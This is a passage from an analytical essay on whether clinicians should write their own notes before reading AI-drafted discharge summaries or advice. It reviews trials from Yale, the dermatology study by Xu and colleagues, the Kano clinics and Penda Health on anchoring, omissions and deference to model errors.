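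Reading first gets worse too, because clinicians can't notice the absence of a fact they don't know. In the original example, the clinician would have written 80% of the facts missing from the draft but noticed only 30% of them when reading, which is three-eighths as many. Now the clinician would have written only 20% of the missing facts. At the same ratio, they would notice 7.5% of them when reading, so reading first leaves 9.25% of facts missing. The two orders now leave almost the same share of facts missing, and neither improves much on the unedited draft. Checking another source, such as the radiology report itself, would help more than changing the order.

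A workflow can also create this overlap. If the model receives the clinician's text before it writes, it may repeat the clinician's choices. Everett, Bunning and colleagues observed this with diagnoses in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinician would then see two matching lists and take the match as confirmation. To keep the lists independent, the software should have the model write from the chart alone and show it the clinician's text only for the comparison.

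### False statements

Comparing the clinician's own text with the draft can expose a false statement in either. If Pettit's resident has written "needs referral to heart failure clinic" and the draft gives an appointment in two weeks, the conflict is a reason to check. But the resident might assume that a colleague has booked the appointment and copy it into a summary that had been correct.

Suppose 100 model drafts contain 10 false statements and 100 summaries written by clinicians contain 5. Suppose also that clinicians who read the drafts first remove half of the false statements, leaving 5. Clinicians who write first correct 3 of their own 5 after comparing the texts, leaving 2, but they also copy some false statements from the drafts. If they copy 2, they finish with 4, slightly fewer than clinicians who read first. If they copy 4, they finish with 6, slightly more. If they adopted false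 statements as readily as the 90% of true facts in the earlier example, they would copy 9 and finish with 11.

A clinician who adds to their own draft everything that only the model included will fix many omissions but also introduce many errors. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues saw something like this when 34 people used a model to write customer support answers (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024). People often added the model's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. A discharge summary written this way could contain both a request that the GP refer Pettit and a statement that the clinic had booked her.

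Checking the source of each addition should help, but a real source that seems to support the model can mislead a clinician more than no source would. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were right and saw a wrong answer from the model gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the model, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

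### What is worth writing first?

Writing a full summary first will probably take longer, although the veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order. Writing first also works less well when clinicians rush. If a rushed clinician omits 40% of facts instead of 20%, the share still missing after writing first with the weaker model nearly doubles, to 7.9%.

The clinician doesn't have to write everything first. The most useful things to write first are probably facts that are nowhere in the chart, such as Pettit's habit of skipping tablets, because the model always omits them. Under the original assumptions about the clinician, 70% of such facts stay missing if the clinician reads first, and 24% if the clinician writes first. A list of current medicines is probably better left to software, which can copy it from the record almost completely, while a clinician working from memory may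 forget several.

Pettit's resident could therefore write a few lines on what the GP must do and what Pettit said before reading the model's draft, and leave the medicines and dates to the model. Those lines are quick to compare with the draft, and they cover the facts most likely to matter if the draft omits them.

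## What have tests of writing before reading found?

The closest test on clinical notes took place at Yale School of Medicine, with students who had written only a few notes before. In May 2025, all 104 first-year students interviewed and examined actors playing patients in a required exam, and each had 48 hours to write a full note on one of their two cases. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes what some of them did when they then saw an ambient scribe's note on the same consultation.

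The scribe, a commercial product from Abridge, worked from recordings of the consultations. Students who volunteered for the study received its note only after handing in their own. They then had another 48 hours to write a "hybrid", taking whatever they wanted from the two notes. Forty-seven students did so, for a $25 meal voucher.

### What the Yale students changed

Eight fourth-year students marked the notes on ten elements of QNOTE, a checklist for clinical notes. The elements include the history, the medicines and the plan, and each has one to four items. An item earns 100 points if it is fully acceptable, 50 if partially acceptable and 0 if unacceptable or missing, and the element's score is the average of its items. The same person marked both of a student's notes, without knowing that they were a pair or that one was a hybrid.

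Seeing the scribe's note made little difference to the students' scores. The average for the history of the illness rose from 87.5 to 87.8, and the average for the assessment, where the student explains what may be wrong, fell from 79.3 to 78.7. Nine of the ten averages fell, but seven of those falls were under five points and could easily be due to chance. The second note was also voluntary, so students may have put less effort into it.

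The largest fall was in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. The share of fully acceptable chief complaints dropped from 44.7% to 34% (from 21 students to 16), and the number of unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. The result was borderline significant (P = .05). Talwalkar tested ten elements without correcting for the number of tests, so even if the scribe's note had no effect, the chance of at least one result like this could be as high as 40%.

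Talwalkar thinks students shortened their own chief complaints to match the scribe's, which is plausible. QNOTE gives full marks for a chief complaint only if it includes how long the symptom has lasted, as in "cough for three weeks" rather than "cough", and only 8 of the 47 scribe notes (17%) gave a duration. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 47 students agreed that the scribe's note was more concise than theirs.

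The evidence for this is indirect, because Talwalkar looked for durations in the scribe's notes but did not trace which students had deleted one. A duration missing from higher up in a note may also still have appeared in the history further down, where scores did not fall. But if the explanation is right, students deleted details from notes they had already written on their own because the scribe's notes left those details out.

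Writing first can't fully prevent this. It makes people think about what to include before they see the model's text, but they can still cut a fact afterwards. Suppose Joan Pettit's resident has written "7 mm nodule, repeat CT in six months" and "skips her tablets on days out", and the model's draft contains neither. The resident will probably keep the first line, because the GP needs to act on it. The second looks more like a detail, and a resident who admires the draft's brevity might cut it.

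The worked example of the two orders assumed that clinicians drop 5% of the facts that only they had included. At Yale, the number of fully acceptable chief complaints fell by nearly a quarter. This suggests that 5% may be too low for facts that seem dispensable, although the Yale figure is a net change in marks rather than a count of deleted facts.

More than half of the students (26 of 47) agreed that the scribe's note left out important details. But the survey was anonymous, so it can't show whether these students were the ones who kept their own details.

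### What the Yale study can't show

No group at Yale read the scribe's note first, so the effect of writing before reading is unknown. Of the hybrids, 34% had fully acceptable chief complaints. If students who started from the scribe's note had reached only 20%, that would mean writing first had protected them, but if they had reached 40%, writing first would look slightly harmful.

Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have preserved the students' own reasoning and reduced anchoring. That is possible, but students who had finished a note also had little reason to change it, whatever the scribe had written. The veterinary radiologists who answered first also seldom changed their answers. Near-identical notes could mean that students resisted a poor text or ignored a good one, and nobody scored the scribe's notes to find out which.

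The results for weaker and stronger students are also hard to interpret. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest overall scores on their own notes improved with the hybrid, while eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. This looks as if the scribe helped weak writers and held back strong ones, and studies of generative AI in other kinds of work have found something similar.

The pattern may instead be regression to the mean. Every score depends partly on luck, since a marker may read one item generously and overlook something in another. The students with the lowest first scores are more likely to have been unlucky, and they would tend to be less unlucky the second time. Their scores would therefore tend to rise, and those of the top group to fall, even if everyone had handed in the same note twice. Using the same marker for both notes removes differences in strictness between markers,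 but not one marker's inconsistency. Students near the maximum of 100 also had much more room to fall than to rise.

A control group that revised its notes without seeing the scribe's would have shown how much of the pattern was due to chance. Talwalkar recommends randomised trials that compare writing first with reading first and include repeated measurements before any AI is involved.

Conditions at Yale also differed from those on a ward. The students had two days for each note and only one conversation to describe. They didn't have to search a chart, and the scribe's note came from the same conversation as theirs. A resident with several patients to discharge has much less time and could miss something in many more places.

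### Physicians who saw the advice first or second

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial of diagnosis with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

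The advice came from a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and comment on each diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the model the case at the start and could use it throughout. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and kept or revised what they had written.

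Two physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI-second group averaged 75% before seeing any advice and 82% afterward. The model alone averaged 87%. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the AI-second group's gain may have come from looking at the case again.

After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the 3-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

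The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on decisions classed as clinically actionable, meaning the final diagnosis and next steps. These are the answers most likely to affect a patient. But the comparison used a simple t-test, which treats each case as independent. Each physician had answered several cases, so the interval is probably too narrow.

The AI-second group still gained a lot from the advice. Their initial answers on these decisions earned full marks in 61 of 146 cases, and scores rose in 52 of the other 85 after the physicians saw the advice. These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. Scores fell in 12 cases, by one point out of four in 11 of them and by two points in the other. In total, the physicians gained 102 points and lost 13.

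Those 12 cases show that a physician can write down a better answer and then abandon it, much as some Yale students seem to have done with durations. They don't show that writing first makes physicians more likely to lose a better answer. The AI-first group never recorded an unaided answer, so we can't tell how often they would have given a better one without the model.

### When the model copies the clinician

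The model's advice differed between the groups. Everett and colleagues sampled 58 cases, half from each group, and checked how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three diagnoses that a physician had written unaided. It did so in 48% of cases in the AI-second group, where the model had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% in the AI-first group, where it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

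The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but its input included both, and it often failed to keep its analysis separate from those answers. The sample is small and covers only two of the six cases, but 14 matches out of 29 compared with one is a large difference.

The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat a physician's and still add others. But each one it repeated left less room for the right diagnosis when the physician had missed it. In about 10% of AI-second cases, the model also failed to display the comparison of the two analyses it was meant to produce.

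The AI-first group's advantage may therefore reflect better advice and not only the order in which physicians saw it. A fairer test would have the model finish its analysis before it received the physician's answers. This happened in a few of the trial's cases. Six participants, all in the AI-second group, did not always follow the procedure. One deviation was to paste in the case without their own answers, which kept the model's analysis independent. Another was to continue an old conversation instead of starting a new one, which left material from an earlier patient in the model's context.

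Everett and colleagues kept all six in the analysis, which is the right choice for estimating how a workflow performs when people sometimes get it wrong. Those six were about 14% of the 43, even though the session was supervised and included a live demonstration and a facilitator. Writing first has more steps than reading first, so people have more chances to skip one.

The researchers planted no errors in the model's advice. The model did better on average than the unaided physicians, so the trial mainly measures how much physicians benefited from it in each order. To measure over-reliance, they would have needed enough cases in which the model was wrong and a way to tell whether physicians followed its advice.

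### Skin lesions and deference

A larger study did include wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians pictures of skin conditions to diagnose. Nature Medicine published the work on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. The numbers here come from the December 2025 preprint.

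Members of the public decided whether each of 12 pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and an AI's suggestion was right for ten of the 12. Physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 pictures from a range of 34 conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two orders and one of four kinds of explanation. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map over the picture, similar pictures, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V's explanation supported that diagnosis whether or not it was correct.

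In the human-first order, people diagnosed the picture without the AI's suggestion, then revised their answer with the suggestion visible. In the AI-first order, they answered with the suggestion visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone made two decisions, so a second try could not by itself explain a difference between the orders.

Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. It differed by half a percentage point among the public and two points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant. For physicians, the confidence interval extends to nine points in one direction and five in the other.

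Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on pictures where the AI was right. Among members of the public, showing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the groups that read GPT-4V's explanations. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of stronger anchoring, and conclude that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

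The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the difference amounts to roughly four physicians. It is also the largest of four comparisons, and the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

The measure is also crude, because it can count physicians as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Without AI, physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions. If the pictures with those suggestions were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still get all of them wrong about three-quarters of the time. This affects both orders equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

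The study also found that wrong suggestions barely reduced physicians' accuracy, but that accuracy was low to begin with and had little room to fall. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall", and it probably does give physicians some protection, since medical students on the same task relied on the AI more.

The physicians also didn't follow the AI very closely overall. With its help, they ranked the correct diagnosis first about 33% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. Many seem to have added its suggestion to their list without ranking it first.

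Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, mentions a different use of the human-first order. The user would give a hypothesis, and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider instead of delivering a verdict. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but it would suit a discharge summary because, once the resident has written one, the model can help most by suggesting what is missing.

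### Why the studies seem to disagree

Everett and colleagues found an advantage for showing clinicians the AI's output first on the most important decisions, and an earlier diagnostic study, Cabitza (2023), found higher accuracy with the same order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians go first. These results can be partly reconciled, because following a model more closely helps when the model is better than the clinician and hurts when it is worse.

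The order of writing and reading can change accuracy only where the clinician and the model would give different answers. The table gives estimates of how often just one of them is right, assuming their mistakes are independent. The second row treats scores from the trial by Everett and colleagues as percentages of correct answers, which is only roughly true, and the third row uses invented figures.

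| Setting | Clinician right alone | Model right | Only the model right | Only the clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Xu and colleagues | 11.5% | 79% | 70% | 2% |
| Physicians in Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 22% | 10% |
| Same physicians with a weaker model | 75% | 60% | 15% | 30% |

Among the physicians who looked at skin, cases where only the model was right were about 30 times as common as cases where only the physician was right. More deference would nearly always have improved their accuracy, even if it harmed their judgement. For the internal medicine physicians the ratio was about two to one, so an order of reading and writing that made them follow the model more would still be expected to raise their accuracy. With the weaker model, it would lower their accuracy. The same cases are often hard for both clinicians and models, which would make the numbers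 in the last two columns smaller but leave the difference between them unchanged.

The two studies also measured different outcomes, so each can be right about its own. Everett and colleagues scored the quality of the answers, so an order that led people to follow more of the AI's good advice scored higher. Xu and colleagues counted people who went wrong whenever the AI did, so the same tendency to follow its advice counted as a fault.

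Across these studies of diagnosis, the order of writing and reading changes average accuracy by a few points at most, and whether writing first helps or hurts depends on the model. The order has a clearer effect on which mistakes people make, as it did among the veterinary radiologists. A hospital with a good model has little reason to require writing first if it cares most about average accuracy, but it has more reason if it worries about the model's rare but serious errors.

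Yale's result doesn't fit into the table because a note isn't right or wrong as a whole. The scribe's note may have been good by most standards and still have led students to remove one useful detail. A single accuracy figure for a drafting tool is little help in predicting what people will do with the particular facts it leaves out.

### Does this apply to discharge summaries?

The most direct test would randomly assign half of the clinicians using a drafting tool in the EHR toolbar to write their own version before opening it. No published study appears to have done this. Studies at Stanford and the Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels examined assistants inside the EHR, but neither compared writing first with reading first. In Kyoto, Takayama and colleagues compared doctors who edited drafts with doctors who wrote alone, and no doctor did both. The Yale students wrote first, but they worked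 outside the EHR, and the study had no group that read first.

Most of the evidence for writing first comes from diagnosis, though some of it probably applies to documents too. People seem more inclined to accept a wrong diagnosis when they see it first, and the same is probably true of a false statement in a discharge summary, such as Pettit's clinic appointment.

The benefit of the model's help also seems to carry over to doctors answering patients' questions. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors wrote answers alone, edited a model's answer or instructed the model. Answers from both methods using the model scored higher than those written alone on all three measures of quality. Of the 432 answers in all, raters judged 14 written alone to be harmful, compared with 7 that were edited and 5 produced by instruction.

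The same doctors said they often left the model's text alone if it was "not completely wrong", even where it differed from what they would normally advise. This resembles the deference found in diagnosis. The patient received the model's usual advice instead of the doctor's, but because that advice was acceptable, a test of diagnosis that looks for errors might not detect the deference.

The diagnostic trials are a much poorer guide to omissions, because they give clinicians all the relevant facts on a page or in a picture. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians had to handle the whole case whether they wrote or read first, because they had to enter it into the model. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases didn't test how clinicians gather information, which is a large part of writing a discharge summary. A resident who has to write first must open some of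 the patient's record and may come across the nodule in Pettit's radiology report, which a resident who reads the draft first may never open.

This is a reason to think that order could matter more for documents than for diagnosis. But the advantage would come from making the resident read the chart rather than from the order itself, so a resident who wrote from memory, or from the same admission note as the model, would gain little. When the Seoul physicians in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* wrote by hand, for example, they often left out the same facts as the model.

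Clinicians may also cut information from a document to make it shorter, whereas they wouldn't drop heart failure from a list of three possible diagnoses for that reason. In *Editing with AI*, doctors cut the answers they edited from an average of 356 characters to 264, and the Yale students may have dropped durations because the scribe's version looked neater. A clinician who writes first and then compares the two texts may prefer the shorter one simply because it is shorter.

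A trial on discharge summaries could separate these effects. Researchers could remove known facts from some drafts, add false ones to others, and compare residents who read the draft first with residents who write first. They would need to withhold the residents' text from the model until it had finished its draft, and record which parts of the chart each resident opened. They would also need a third group that read the radiology reports and other key documents before seeing the draft but wrote nothing. If that group caught as many nodules missing from the drafts as the residents who wrote first, hospitals could ask residents only to read those documents before seeing the draft.

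Such a trial should count the false statements clinicians add after writing, as well as the facts they lose. Writing first does not stop a clinician from accepting bad advice later. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in Kenyan clinics where staff wrote the first version, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations from a model still appeared in the final notes.

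## What happened when clinics had staff write first and the model comment?

Clinics in Nigeria and Kenya have tried write-first workflows during real consultations. Staff wrote a note and treatment plan, the model commented, and the staff decided whether to change anything. The studies show what people do with a model's comments on text they have already written, though most of the staff had less training than physicians and their notes recorded a single visit instead of a hospital stay.

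### Two versions of each note in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. The health worker took a history and wrote a note with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice. The EHR sent the note to a model, which returned comments while the patient was still there. The health worker then wrote a revised version.

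A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and nobody carried out the health worker's plan. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had requested them. After the results came back, the physician judged both versions of the health worker's note without being told which one the model had influenced.

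This design can reveal facts that are missing from a note. Suppose a woman comes in with back pain and the health worker never asks whether it hurts to urinate. The note may be consistent, with a sensible treatment for a strained muscle, so a reviewer who sees only the note has no reason to object. A physician who asks the question, or a urine test, can show that she has an infection.

The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. After 95% of consultations, they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians and the laboratory found much less improvement.

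| Measure | First version | After the model's comments | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician found any treatment error | 64% | 63% | No |
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | 43% | No |
| Missing medicine | 38% | 36% | Yes |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | 39% | Yes |
| Tests of little clinical use, per 100 patients | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Patients with anaemia but no test requested | 45 of 49 | 44 of 49 | No |
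| Patients with a urinary infection but no test requested | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | No |
| Patients with malaria but no test requested | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | No |
| Wrong treatment decision for these three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% | No |

The comments filled a few gaps in prescriptions and advice, but about two in five plans still lacked something the physician thought the patient needed. Some of those gaps were unavoidable because the physician had test results that the health worker did not. Both versions of the plans had this disadvantage, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

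The health workers requested 27 more anaemia tests after reading the comments, and only one came back positive. The physicians did no better, also requesting tests for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia. Neither the notes nor the physicians' examinations would have revealed most of these cases without the extra laboratory tests.

The extra case of malaria treatment without a test occurred because a health worker misused the model's comment. The model had advised making sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

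### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patients

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to academic physicians, who had more training than the clinic physicians but never met the patients. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the first versions, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The clinic physicians found errors in 93% of the first versions for the same patients, and the rate was only about 4 points lower after revision, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

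The researchers picked these patients because the clinic physicians had rated the first plan as especially harmful or the two versions as very different, so the 93% figure is not typical. With only 59 patients, the gap between 16 points and 4 is also uncertain, but it raises doubts about studies in which doctors judge a tool only by reading notes.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The researchers instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in the sample response they published, for a woman with a joint problem and a blood pressure of 163/107, the model first recommended measuring the pressure again and treating it if it stayed high. The academic physicians saw more benefit in changes of this kind than the clinic physicians did.

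Either group could be right. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, and a doctor dealing with a patient's painful knee may undervalue that. But the clinic physicians had talked to the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that the patients would keep taking the tablets. The laboratory tests can't show which group is right, because they covered other conditions.

The health workers were also poor at telling useful suggestions from unhelpful ones. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. According to a comparison by GPT-5, 53% of these changes would have brought the note closer to the physician's plan and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that agreed with the physician and 34% of those that didn't. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, as the anaemia results show, but such a small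 difference suggests that writing their own plan first did little to protect the health workers from poor advice.

### Penda's first version, opened with a button

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, has had two versions, and both used GPT-4o in the studies described here. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician wrote in the record and then clicked a button to get the model's comments.

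In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. They found hallucinations in 3.4% of the model's responses. In one, the model misread "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note didn't mention hydration. A clinician who copied that sentence would record hydration as normal when it might not have been checked.

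The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. In one case, a clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an antibiotic the patient should not have had. Penda's follow-up checks found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations.

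The model's comments also removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits, more than the 67 in which harmful advice reached the final note. But according to the study's calculations, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, compared with 58% of the harmful advice. The real difference is probably smaller.

The researchers re-examined the 37 responses that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns and found that in many of them, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note. The clinician could "adopt" this advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. Writing first doesn't protect against this kind of error. If Joan Pettit's resident writes the wrong dose and the model approves it, the resident has even less reason to check.

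### The second version, which comments during the visit

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model reads the record each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, and moves to another. A green mark means the model found no problem. A yellow mark offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red mark brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

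Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next and felt awkward about changing the plan. Comments that arrive after the clinician has written the plan can therefore be too late, even if the patient is still in the building.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated 5,666 of the records. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which makes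 GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

A later trial of the second version followed patients more closely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool.

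The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted comparison shows a clear effect.

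The two figures point in opposite directions, probably in part because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. This kind of imbalance can reverse a result. Suppose treatment fails for 5% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B without the tool, and for 4% and 0.5% with it. If 800 of the 1,000 patients in the tool group attend clinic A, and 800 of the 1,000 in the control group attend clinic B, the tool group will have 33 failures and the control group only 18, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

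Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds. The tool group had slightly more failures, which readers could easily miss.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate of the tool's true effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

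### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Among patients treated without the tool, 98% avoided treatment failure, so even a real improvement in care could prevent only a few failures. Two weeks is also too short to see many of the benefits of treating a condition such as high blood pressure. And a better prescription doesn't help patients who can't afford the medicine or stop taking it.

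The note can also improve more than the care does. Penda's software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record. If a clinician copies "return if the fever lasts more than three days" but never says it to the parents, the note becomes more complete without making the child safer. A reviewer can't tell from the note whether the parents heard the advice. The academic physicians in Kano had the same problem, since they couldn't check the notes against the patient.

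The trial's results for particular conditions give some reason to suspect this. Clinicians with the tool did not prescribe antibiotics more appropriately for patients with fever. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool. These differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups were small. But if the better ratings reflected much better care, some of these results should probably have improved too.

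Better notes may still be valuable because the next clinician depends on them. If Pettit's summary mentions the nodule, her GP can order the second scan, and any benefit may come months later. A trial that followed her for two weeks after discharge would not detect that benefit.

### What does it mean when a note doesn't change?

In the review of Penda's first version, clinicians left the record unchanged in 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%). This was probably often sound judgement, since acting on every suggestion would have meant many unnecessary changes. The reviewers found no safety concern in 63% of the initial notes, but the model suggested something new about the patient's management in 99% of its responses.

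In 362 of the 917 visits with unchanged notes (about 40%), however, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model. The record doesn't show whether these clinicians considered the advice and disagreed, skimmed it, or had stopped expecting it to be useful. Clinicians at Penda said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit their clinics, for example when it recommended tests the clinics couldn't do.

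Korom and colleagues looked for the causes by tracking how often the model's last comment on some part of a visit was still red. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Some warnings arrived too late because the system was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. In an early design, acknowledging one red warning triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, and most people caught in that loop would probably start clicking without reading.

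Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write during the visit and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. Much of the earlier inaction was therefore not deliberate disagreement with the model. But clinicians who know that managers are counting red warnings may also learn to write whatever turns them green. The physicians who rated the records found fewer errors, but their ratings, like the model's warnings, were based only on what the clinicians had written.

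A changed note doesn't prove that the clinician used the advice well, either. In the randomised trial, the panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were ignored warnings, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

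### Facts that nobody asked about

A model that reads only the clinician's note can't supply facts the clinician didn't ask about or record. To test how much this mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the health worker's plan, and generated the comments again. Test suggestions that agreed with the physician rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and those that disagreed fell from 49 to 42. Prescription suggestions hardly changed. Missing information therefore explains some of the poor advice, though the physician's notes may have been incomplete too.

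The model can still prompt clinicians to look for facts missing from the note. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. When the alert appeared, the note included the heart rate but not the murmur. If the boy's heart rate had been normal, there would have been no particular reason for the model to suggest listening to his heart.

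In early tests, the tool gave so many red warnings about incomplete histories that clinicians would have had to drastically change how they worked, so Penda made it more lenient. Penda kept the red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. This was a reasonable compromise, but it means that a green mark doesn't show that the history is complete.

In Kano, the model was instructed to suggest questions the health worker could ask. It proposed more than one change per patient to the history or examination, but health workers followed only about 22% of these, compared with 44% of suggestions about prescriptions. Asking another question means going back to the patient, while changing a prescription takes a few keystrokes. The suggestions most likely to uncover a missing fact were therefore among those health workers followed least often.

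A model given only Pettit's discharge summary could likewise generate a question about whether the CT scan showed anything besides the absence of a clot. The resident would have to open the radiology report to answer it. The model's comments could also prompt the resident to ask Pettit whether she takes her tablets every day.

### Did writing first make a difference?

These studies don't show whether writing first made a difference, because no group saw the model's plan before writing its own. The Kano study compares each health worker's first version with the revised one to measure what the comments added, but it had no group that revised without comments, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The Penda trial compares clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so its result combines the effects of the advice, the warnings and the timing.

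Penda's second version is also only partly write-first. Clinicians write the history before the model comments on it, but they may have read several comments by the time they write the treatment plan. Comments on the history could influence the plan, much as a draft would. In Kano, the health workers finished their whole plan before they saw any comments.

A clinic could test the order by having its staff record the history and examination, then randomly assigning them to see the model's suggested plan before or after writing their own. A physician would examine every patient independently, as in Kano, so the researchers could also count the facts missing from each group's notes.

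## Does writing first cost too much time to be followed?

Clinicians would probably lose little time by writing a few lines before the draft appears, because drafting tools have saved little measured time so far. Writing a whole summary first would take much longer, and busy clinicians would look for ways around it. No study has timed a write-first rule inside an EHR, so any estimate has to start from how much time clinicians save when they read the draft first.

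### Time saved on replies to patients

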